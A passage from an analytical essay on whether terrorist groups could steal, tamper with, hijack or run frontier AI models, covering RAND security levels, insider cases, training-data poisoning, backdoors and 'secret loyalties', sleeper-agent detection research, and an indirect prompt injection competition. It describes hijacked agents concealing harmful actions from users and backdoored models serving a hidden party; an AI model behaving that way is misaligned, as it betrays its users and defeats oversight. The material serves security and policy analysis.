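| OC4 | 100 people with experience in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
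| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The table leaves out some important advantages. An OC3 gang starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks. OC4 and OC5 attackers can also rely on a state for legal cover and intercepted communications. Disgruntled employees have much less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang, but RAND puts them in the same category because they have access and because defending against them costs a company about as much.

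Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five capacities, so a company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack. SL1 consists of standard commercial products and sensible settings, and protects only against the least capable attackers. A company at SL2 applies the industry's best practices everywhere, keeps the weights on guarded servers and tracks every copy, but has little protection against its own staff. A company at SL3 assumes that an attacker already has some access to its systems. It keeps the weights in a few places, gives few people access to them, requires those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy, and maintains two independent layers of security.

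SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The benefit of the limit is easy to calculate:

time to copy the model = size of the files ÷ rate at which data can leave

Someone could copy a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If hardware limited the rate to ten megabits per second, the copying would take more than 18 days, giving the company much longer to notice. RAND claims only that a system at the highest security level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and it says some of the necessary measures were not yet feasible in 2024.

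### How to read a feasibility estimate

RAND's experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. RAND (2024) gave an example when it announced the study: an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software used to build and run a model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance.

These figures cover only one of the 38 methods, so they are not the chances of stealing a model. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The estimates also assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, so an attacker would probably do worse against a leading AI developer.

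Suppose a theft requires k steps, and p₁ to pₖ are the chances that each step works once the earlier ones have. Then:

chance of theft = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If the theft takes three steps, an attacker with a 20% chance of completing each has a 0.8% chance of getting the weights, while one with an 80% chance at each has a 51% chance. The stronger attacker is four times as likely to complete any one step but 64 times as likely to complete the theft.

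Repeated attempts work in the attackers' favour. If n groups try independently and each has a chance P, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If a hundred groups each had an independent 0.8% chance of stealing the weights, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, because many amateurs try the same flaws, and a company that fixes a flaw stops everyone relying on it. A hundred terrorist groups are also unlikely to try. The calculation fits criminals better, and a criminal who stole the weights might sell them.

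RAND scored each method at OC3 for whoever in that category is best at it, which may be an employee for one method and a criminal gang for another. A terrorist group with no employee to help it and no experienced hackers will therefore do worse than the OC3 scores suggest. The experts agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about states, but they were very unsure about the AI-specific methods at every level. RAND also warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat because many attacks never become public.

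### Where terrorist groups fall on the scale

RAND names "well-resourced terrorist organizations" among its examples of OC3, but says that a category's definition takes precedence over its title. To meet the definition, a terrorist organisation would need the equivalent of ten experienced security professionals working for months with existing infrastructure. A lone attacker is at OC1, or at OC2 if he is a professional hacker. Most underground cells probably belong at the same levels.

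Money is the easiest requirement for a rich group to meet, but it is not enough. Even by the lowest estimates of its wealth, Aum Shinrikyo could have funded a $1 million OC3 operation many times over, and a $10 million OC4 operation too. By budget alone, it would have been in the same category as an intelligence agency.

Skilled operators are much scarcer. The Islamic State's best-known hacker, Junaid Hussain from Birmingham, belonged to a circle known for hijacking social media accounts and publishing the personal details of American military personnel. Breaking into a well-defended company and removing terabytes of data is much harder. An American drone strike killed Hussain in Raqqa in 2015, so holding territory can protect a group's hackers from arrest but not from airstrikes. But Aum recruited trained scientists, and a future movement could attract security professionals in the same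 way.

Terrorist groups vary in patience, but al-Qaida thinks in decades, and a few months of preparation would hardly deter it. The harder problem is that any group's hackers must stay hidden and funded for the whole operation, and a police investigation can ruin their schedule, as one did Aum's. An intelligence agency's hackers can work on the same target day after day with less risk of interruption.

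#### Could a group hire what it lacks?

A rich group could try to hire a criminal gang to supply the people, experience and infrastructure. The group might use a middleman to hide its identity, and criminals who break into companies for money might not ask many questions.

Criminal hackers would have good reasons to refuse customers they knew to be terrorists, because the job would bring intelligence agencies after them as well as the police. The terrorists, for their part, could not easily judge whether the hackers were competent, or whether they were undercover officers. They also couldn't be sure they had bought the right files until they managed to run them. And a gang that held the weights of a frontier model could offer them to a government or a rival company, either of which could probably outbid any terrorist group.

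A rich group could therefore reach OC3 by hiring, but is unlikely to get further. OC4 differs in having access to the powers of a state, which no criminal gang can sell. A government could lend them, but the operation would then effectively be the government's. For a group without a state sponsor, OC3 is a reasonable upper limit, so what matters most about the defences is whether they reach SL3.

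### How secure the leading companies are

In 2024 RAND said that none of the security measures it considered most urgent was in wide use, although companies could have adopted all of them within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 more detailed controls, adapted from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. A company could introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months, so one that began when the plan was published would finish between February and August 2027.

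On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

Some of the criticism was on the record. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

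Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required companies and governments to cooperate. It had already conceded much of the criticism in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which according to Gupta acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic said it was investing in stronger safeguards but did not believe that any leading developer had yet reached the level required. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources, though it does not place Anthropic's security on RAND's scale. Gupta's account includes no statement from OpenAI.

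Most of the alarm was about China. For a terrorist group, it matters more whether a company is at SL3 or just below it, because a company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, while one just below may not. 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the report, describes SL3 as enough to stop criminals and other hackers who don't work for a state. If both companies are at SL3, a terrorist group without state backing would probably fail to steal their weights.

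If they are just below SL3, their vulnerability to terrorists depends on which measures they lack. SL3 requires protection against both outside hackers and employees, so a company could defend itself well against a criminal gang and still fall short because it trusted too many of its own staff. Anthropic's admission suggests that protection against insiders may be the weaker of the two, in which case terrorists would have to find a sympathetic employee.

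Other developers may also be easier targets than these two companies. A thief can choose the developer with the best combination of a good model and bad security, and the Financial Times report does not rate Google, xAI or any Chinese company.

聯合新聞網 says that going beyond SL3 would slow development, because companies would have to disconnect systems from outside networks, control the global supply chain more tightly and restrict employees' access. Rosen thinks they would also need classified threat assessments from the American government. No company wants to accept these restrictions and delays while its competitors avoid them.

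The models are becoming more attractive to steal. Gupta reports that American officials had just disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards that protect banks, communications and national security information. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although Daily Sabah notes that a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Terrorists who stole such a model would still need encrypted messages worth reading, and terrorist groups mostly haven't been collecting those for years, as states have.

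### Leaks and unauthorised access so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that outside hackers have broken into a leading developer and copied the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only modest reassurance, because a spy who had done it would keep quiet and the victim might not know. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

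Weights have leaked without a break-in. RAND counts at least one such leak, and perhaps two, of a model that was among the best of its day. In early 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that some early customers had received. A terrorist could have downloaded either model without knowing anything about hacking.

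The most important recent case involved access to a model rather than its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the general public. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, writes that outsiders reportedly gained access within days. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was hosted using information that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. They used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story.

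SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* describes the intruders as a handful of people linked to the chat platform Discord. Anthropic said they got in through a vendor's systems and that its own systems were not affected. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other unreleased Anthropic models. This could be true even if Anthropic's systems were not affected, because a vendor's systems might give access to several models that run elsewhere.

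There is no sign that the group copied any weights. It could use the model only until someone revoked its access, so it had far less control than if it had stolen a copy. But Anthropic had restricted the model because it was dangerous, and a few people, one of them a contractor, were soon using it. They seem to have had far fewer resources than an OC3 gang. A closed model can therefore be well protected against theft but much less so against unauthorised use, because every partner company with access has its own contractors and weaknesses.

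### Can AI replace the missing hackers?

Anthropic warns in its September 2026 misuse report that hackers working alone can now build attacks as advanced as those once limited to state-backed groups, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* reports the company's view that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, but gives no figures for this. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they show what some attackers can do rather than what most achieve.

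Government tests give some independent support. In the British and American governments' simulated cyberattack, the best American systems completed most of the 32 steps on average, while Kimi K3 got about halfway. Getting halfway may be worth nothing to a thief, who would still not have the weights. But a small improvement in reliability could take models from usually failing at a long attack to usually succeeding. If each of 32 steps works 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%.

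A simulation also differs from a break-in at an AI company, where people watch the network and can change it during the attack. The strongest evidence from outside a simulation is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Of the resources on RAND's scale, agents would mostly reduce the need for people and time. OC3 differs from OC2 largely in having ten professionals instead of one and several months instead of several weeks. A single hacker directing a team of agents could plausibly close much of that gap for the digital part of a theft. But agents can't bribe a guard in person, walk into a data centre or provide the legal cover that a state can. AI could therefore bring more groups up to OC3 without bringing any to OC4.

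The group would also have to get hold of the agents. The best hacking models are closed, and their developers watch for this kind of use and block much of it. Anyone can get open-weight models, but judging by K3, they are considerably worse at long attacks. A group would therefore already need some of the ability it wants from a stolen model in order to steal one. This obstacle gets smaller as open-weight models improve.

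#### Help for the defenders

AI also helps defenders, especially AI companies, because they have their newest models before anyone else does. A company can use its newest model to search its own software for flaws months before an outsider has anything comparable, an advantage that a hospital or a small contractor lacks. If a terrorist waits for open models to catch up with closed ones, the developer has the same amount of time to repair its defences.

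The advantage is greatest for software flaws, but thieves have other ways in. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently rated human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, as the most serious kind of threat to AI companies' research secrets. Automated code review cannot stop an employee from being indiscreet. Tom's Hardware similarly noted of the Mythos case that AI tools struggle to prevent deception and break-ins at other companies.

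AI tools can also create new weaknesses for their owners. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's internal coding assistant may be able to read nearly all of the company's software and could reveal material to employees who aren't supposed to see it. Someone might also tamper with training data so that a model later collects or leaks secrets.

Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more. The leading developers will probably roughly keep pace with non-state attackers in software security, but vendors, smaller developers and anyone else who holds a copy of the weights will probably fall behind.

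### Stolen research know-how

Someone who can't get the weights might try to steal the ideas behind them instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights account for much of AI's progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so each year the same chips could do nearly three times as much as the year before.

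Ideas are also much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the heads of its researchers. Some of the most valuable ideas are so compact that an employee could give one away on the phone or at a party. Twenty experts who assessed the methods of stealing such ideas found several that even an amateur could use, mostly because these methods rely on mistakes by the company or its staff.

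For a terrorist group, though, stealing a training method would usually be much less useful than stealing a model's weights. The group could run the stolen model as it is, but a training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. Training is expensive even for DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

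Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be more helpful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stealing the technique before its publication would not have given someone a model to use, but they could have used it to improve every large model they trained afterwards. Aum would probably have had no large models to apply it to.

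Some know-how requires much less. Techniques for adjusting a finished model or getting better work out of it can be cheap and simple. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these techniques could let a small team, or even one person, make a model that anyone can download more capable. A terrorist group with a few good programmers would therefore gain more from a trick for improving an open-weight model than from the complete plan of a frontier training run, though it could try to sell the plan to somebody able to use it.

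### Distillation

Distillation requires no break-in, because any customer can collect a closed model's answers and train another model on them. RAND counts it among the 38 ways of taking a model, although the copy has different weights and may be worse than the original.

Anthropic says the largest campaign it has seen against Claude came from people linked to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and Alibaba is a competitor. Qubit reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million interactions to the campaign between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day if it ran for the full three months.

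A terrorist group could not do this on anything like the same scale. It would need thousands of accounts, a lot of money and a way to ask millions of questions unnoticed. It would then need the chips and expertise to train a large model on the answers. A group that could do all that would already be close to the highest level of control.

Copying a closed model's skill in one subject is more realistic than copying the whole model. A few programmers could collect thousands of its answers on that subject and use them to adjust an open-weight model, which takes far less computing than training a new one. But the closed model would refuse many of the questions that terrorists most want answered, and refusals would teach the copy very little. The method would work best for harmless skills, such as writing ordinary software, which open-weight models already have.

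Terrorists may benefit more from distillation by companies than from doing it themselves. If a developer distills some of a frontier model's abilities into another model and publishes the weights, anyone can download them. This shortens the lag between closed and open models, so a group that waits can get a better model without stealing anything.

Qubit also reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, send some of their users' conversations to Claude without telling the users. If so, some of the conversations of an extremist who chose a Chinese chatbot to avoid American monitoring might still reach an American company.

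### What the law requires

Current law requires developers to protect their models but mostly lets them decide how well. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify one of RAND's security levels. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. It asks developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, a description that covers terrorists.

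California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes and copying. They must do what they have published, but they can choose how much to promise. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. As passed, it counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a company that discovered a theft before anyone was harmed might not have to report it under that provision.

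At the federal level, the June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary review before release. RAND has examined how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where a company can't decide for itself what is adequate. Neuberger has called for compulsory improvements. A rule requiring RAND's 262 controls would give a regulator something definite to check, and most companies could comply without the disruption of SL4. It would do little to stop a major intelligence agency, but it would be aimed at roughly the strongest attack that a terrorist group could mount without state support.

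## Insiders, tampered models and hijacked agents

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs machines to run them on. A group could avoid that problem by taking control of a system that somebody else already runs. It could work through an employee, tamper with a model before its developer releases it, hijack a user's agent, or occupy the building where the model runs.

### Insiders

An insider already has a badge, a company laptop and colleagues who answer his questions. He may have taken the job to betray the company, or he may have changed his views years after joining. Outsiders can also bribe him or threaten his family.

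A forum post, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, warns that someone who wanted to cause mass suffering could apply for a job at an AI developer, because malice is hard to spot in a person who behaves decently. One sceptical reader estimated their own chances of getting in through an acquaintance of a famous founder: a 1% chance of meeting the founder, a 0.5% chance of becoming a trusted ally, a 2% chance that he would be the first to build AGI, and a 5% chance of then taking it from him. That comes to one in 20 million, though the reader thought that total dedication might raise the chance to one in 10,000. These numbers are guesses, and the reader assumed that an infiltrator has to get close to the boss, whereas the people in the known cases were much more junior.

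#### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. For about a year from May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account while he looked for work, and then investors, in China. The Wire China's account of his trial puts the total at more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Google described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

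The stolen files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But in August 2026 the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He then sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing.

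Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the documents. A terrorist group would have had less use for the documents than Ding's start-up did, since it could hardly get Google's chips made.

Google had plenty of data about what Ding was doing but missed much of it, partly because its software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and closed the case. About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour, 19 months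 after his first upload.

Ding got caught because he told investors, on stage, that he could copy Google's technology. A terrorist with the same access would have no reason to do that, so the case suggests, worryingly, that a discreet insider might last longer. It is more reassuring about how much one person can reach, because Google's systems blocked Ding from some of the internal documents he tried to open in his last days at the company.

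#### Interference with live systems and training

Ding only copied things. At other companies, people low in the hierarchy have allegedly changed how a model behaved or disrupted its training.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, kept telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It had blamed a similar incident in February on another employee, who had come from OpenAI. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and a round-the-clock monitoring team, The Decoder reports.

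So if xAI's explanations are right, one person altered what a leading chatbot told the public, twice in four months. But users noticed the May change within a day because the answers were so strange, and xAI reversed it. A subtler change might have gone unnoticed for longer.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has accused a doctoral intern of tampering with a team's model training in June and July 2024 out of anger over resource allocation, and sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), as TechNode (2024) reported. Posts on Chinese social media put the damage as high as $10 million, according to Fortune (2024), but ByteDance says the tampering affected only one research project. If the accusation is true, someone in a junior position disrupted a training project for about two months.

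OpenAI found a suspect much faster in October 2026. Prosecutors charged one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device a few days after he allegedly planted it, and saw no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

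AI companies train their staff to expect such approaches. Mint describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a spy takes a child to a playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child. Other warnings cover bribes, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction. The companies mostly have rivals and foreign governments in mind. But as the forum post points out, terrorists may be willing to threaten employees or break into a building when an ordinary cybercriminal would think it too dangerous.

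#### Extremists in other industries

There is no known case of a terrorist group having a member inside a leading AI developer, but there has been one in aviation. Rajib Karim, who supported a Bangladeshi jihadist group, got a job as a software engineer at British Airways in 2007. By early 2010 he was exchanging encrypted messages with Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaida preacher in Yemen. Karim told him that he could disrupt the airline's computers at great cost to the company. Awlaki was more interested in whether Karim knew anyone who could get a package onto a flight to the United States. Police arrested Karim that February, and a court later sentenced him to 30 years.

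Al-Qaida therefore had a willing insider with access to a large company's computers, but Awlaki, who was directing him, wanted a bomb on a plane. This fits a pattern, since terrorist groups generally prefer weapons they know. Someone in Awlaki's position might choose differently today if the insider's computers ran a frontier model, but he would have to believe that the model could be more useful to him than a bomb.

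Security checks at hiring may miss people who adopt extremist views later. Ilyass Boughalab passed a check and worked for a contractor at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium for about three years, then left in 2012 to fight in Syria. Nobody has shown that he damaged the plant. AI companies could face the same problem, and they have hired thousands of people very quickly.

The better protection is to let nobody do anything critical alone. In *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers could tamper with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that companies require several people to approve changes to training data and the release of a model. An infiltrator would then need an accomplice in the right job or a careless colleague. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about executives, who can often override such rules. A secret jihadist as chief executive is somewhat implausible. A more plausible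 infiltrator is a junior researcher with direct access to the training process, which they also warn about.

### Tampered models

A group that cannot take or command a model might try to change it in advance, so that it later does something useful to the group while someone else is using it. Banerjee and Aarne call this subversion, and distinguish it from sabotage, which only makes a model worse. The ByteDance intern's alleged tampering would be sabotage.

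The mildest form of subversion is a political slant. An evaluator can usually detect it by asking the model enough political questions, because the slant is always present.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it, which makes it harder to find. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one government department, and any test that did not resemble that department's work would miss the flaw.

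A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests against those of the model's users or owner. Whoever plants it does not have to foresee each situation, because the model works out how to help them. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their circumstances to do this, but may soon have both. In their view, the same method could plant either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, but a loyalty requires a more capable model.

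#### Where tampering can enter

Models first learn from enormous collections of public text. Anyone can publish text, so outsiders can try to influence this stage without breaking into anything. But they can't control whether the developer collects their text, filters it out, or trains on it in a way that has the intended effect.

Developers then train the model further on smaller, mostly private datasets that teach it how to behave. An attacker usually needs an insider to reach these. An insider can also achieve more with the same effort, because he can see what the company checks for.

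After training, an attacker with enough access could replace the finished model with an altered copy or, as the xAI employee did, change its standing instructions. Companies can catch a replacement by comparing the running model's digital fingerprint with that of the model they approved. People who download an altered open-weight model have to trust whoever altered it.

#### How likely terrorists are to try

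Banerjee and Aarne judge terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to attempt an attack of this kind, and less likely than states to succeed, but give no percentages. They think terrorists would mainly want to bias a model with millions of users towards their cause, or to damage American military systems, for example by planting a backdoor in autonomous drones. Small budgets and limited skills would push them towards crude poisoning of public data, which is easier to detect and counter. Retaliation or prosecution might deter them.

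A terrorist group probably could not achieve either aim by poisoning training data. Crude poisoning of public text might conceivably give a chatbot a political slant, but Banerjee and Aarne themselves call a broad slant straightforward to detect, so evaluators would probably catch it. A drone's software presumably learns from military data that outsiders cannot edit.

Deterrence, however, probably counts for less than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Al-Qaida and the Islamic State have been under American attack for years, so the threat of retaliation for a poisoned dataset adds little. But tampering is a poor way to send a message. It works only while nobody knows about it, it may take months to have any effect, and a group that claimed credit would tell the developer what to fix. "Moderately likely" therefore looks somewhat high for present-day groups, and Banerjee and Aarne cite no attempt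 by one.

Their view that terrorists would probably fail holds up better, though part of the reasoning behind it is weak. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted text in public code collections used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek's filters evidently did not stop him, and users could then exploit the text to bypass the model's safeguards. If one person can do that, limited resources alone won't keep terrorists out. But R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone who wanted it without safeguards could already alter a downloaded copy. The case shows that an outsider can get a crude backdoor into a well-known model, though such a backdoor may be of little use.

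There is experimental evidence for this too. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes, and bigger models did not need more. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number could poison a model of any size. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than a frontier model. The backdoor also only made the models produce gibberish, which is very different from making them serve a cause.

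Filters make poisoning harder. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to get about 250,000 into the collection. Banerjee and Aarne stress that this would still be only roughly 0.0003% of the training data. A state with a budget and a staff might manage it, but for a terrorist cell it is a large and rather conspicuous project whose result the cell can't predict.

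Two developments would change the assessment. First, Banerjee and Aarne expect AI's help with hacking to make moderately skilled attackers dangerous through sheer numbers. Second, a group with a convert inside a developer would no longer depend on public data. Banerjee and Aarne treat insiders as a separate category and rate them moderately likely to attack too, but the dangerous case is an insider working with an outside group.

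#### How well detection works

Defenders do much better when they have access to the model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

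In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a simpler method on models with planted backdoors. They trained a detector on each model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the detector identified which was which more than 99% of the time.

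These results are encouraging for developers but much less so for customers who buy access to a closed model, because they are in the same position as the fourth team. In both experiments, researchers also planted the behaviour themselves, in models that are now old. A real attacker could study the published detectors and plan around them. Catching the poisoned data before training may be harder still. Banerjee and Aarne describe one experiment in which an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve, but still could not filter out the poisoned examples.

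### Hijacked agents

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents to do its work, and it can mistake text in them for instructions from its user. Someone who plants such text can make another person's agent do something its user never asked for. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. About 8,600 attempts (3%) succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

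As with stealing weights, repeated attempts improve the odds. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after eight tries against the weakest of these models and after roughly 140 against the strongest. In practice attempts aren't independent, and newer models have replaced both.

A hijacker gains only limited control. The agent can do only what its user has allowed, so one that books travel might waste money or leak an itinerary, but it can't be turned into a weapons adviser with access to a laboratory. The hijacker usually can't choose whose agent reads his text or talk to the agent afterwards. He also doesn't gain control of the model itself, which continues to work normally for everyone else.

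The hijack is also brief, normally ending with the task or when the user notices something odd. A developer that finds the planted text can block it for all its customers at once. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could carry the planted instructions into later ones, which is a good reason to monitor what agents store.

A few minutes might still be enough for a group that wanted to commit one destructive act and happened to reach an agent that controlled something important, such as a power company's software. Most of the danger would then come from the permissions the company had given the agent. A company can reduce that danger by requiring a person to approve any irreversible action.

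### Seizing a data centre

Frontier models run in data centers, which are large and easy to find. Armed groups have seized industrial sites before. In January 2013, jihadists took over a gas plant near In Amenas, in the Algerian desert, with hundreds of workers inside. Algerian forces ended the siege after four days, and about 40 workers died.

Gunmen who took a data centre in the same way would have very little hope of using the model. On-site staff mostly look after power, cooling and broken hardware. The engineers who can give the model instructions work elsewhere and connect over a network, which the developer or cloud provider would cut as soon as it understood what was happening. A careful company also encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere, so a stolen disk would be useless on its own, and threatening the technicians would not help if none of them had the keys.

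The occupiers would also need specialists to work undisturbed for days or weeks to get anything running under their own control. During that time, police would have the building surrounded, and it would depend on outside electricity. The developer could meanwhile serve its customers from other sites.

Seizing a data centre would be less hopeless for a movement that captured the whole city around it, as the Islamic State captured Mosul. Nobody would storm the building within a week, and some of the staff might stay. But the developer could still withhold the keys, so the movement would have the chips but not a closed model. It could try to run an open-weight model on them, if it could keep the electricity on and its enemies did not bomb the building.

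Occupying or wrecking a data centre could still do a lot of harm. When a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's buildings in Strasbourg in March 2021, about 3.6 million websites went offline, and some customers permanently lost data because they had no copy elsewhere. An attack on a major AI site could interrupt services that hospitals and governments had come to rely on, delay the training of a new model and destroy chips worth billions of dollars. That might well satisfy extremists who want to stop AI. A group that wanted to use AI would gain only hostages and publicity, which it could get more easily elsewhere.

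### Which route gives the most control

| Route | Most control it could give | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Command of the developer's running systems, or possession of the weights | The company notices and revokes his access, though a copy of the weights would remain |
| Tampered model | Influence over what the model does for other people, in ways fixed beforehand | The developer finds the hidden behaviour and retrains or withdraws the model |
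| Hijacked agent | Use without safeguards, within one user's permissions | The task finishes, or someone spots the planted text |
| Seized data centre | None over a closed model | Operators cut the connection and police retake the building |

Tampering doesn't fit any of the five levels, because someone who plants a backdoor can't ask the model for advice or give it a new task. He can only wait for the behaviour he planted. Tampering ranks above hijacking because one successful attack could affect everyone who uses the model, possibly for months. A secret loyalty in an AGI would rank higher, perhaps above everything else in the table, since the system would keep pursuing the planter's interests without orders. That would require a more capable model than Banerjee and Aarne think exists, and most likely someone inside the company to plant the loyalty.

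A terrorist group is most likely to get the kind of control that is least useful to it, because the more useful kinds are generally harder to get. Anyone can plant text for an agent to read, but an insider with the right permissions may take years to place or recruit. The exception is a sympathiser who already works at a developer and approaches the group himself, as Karim did with Awlaki, because he would bring the access with him.

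## Running a captured system: hardware, skill, sponsors and time

A group that stole a closed model's weights would have to find machines that could run them, then keep those machines running while several governments searched for the group.

### What a stolen model needs to run on

AI chips work quickly only with weights that are in their own memory, so the size of a model determines the smallest machine that can usefully run it:

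memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs one terabyte of memory for its weights. It also needs memory for the text it is reading and writing, and long tasks need a lot. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot published in 2025, is about this size. According to *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, the smallest set-up that can handle long documents at one byte per parameter has 16 Nvidia H800 chips. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.28 terabytes, which leaves 0.28 terabytes for everything except the weights.

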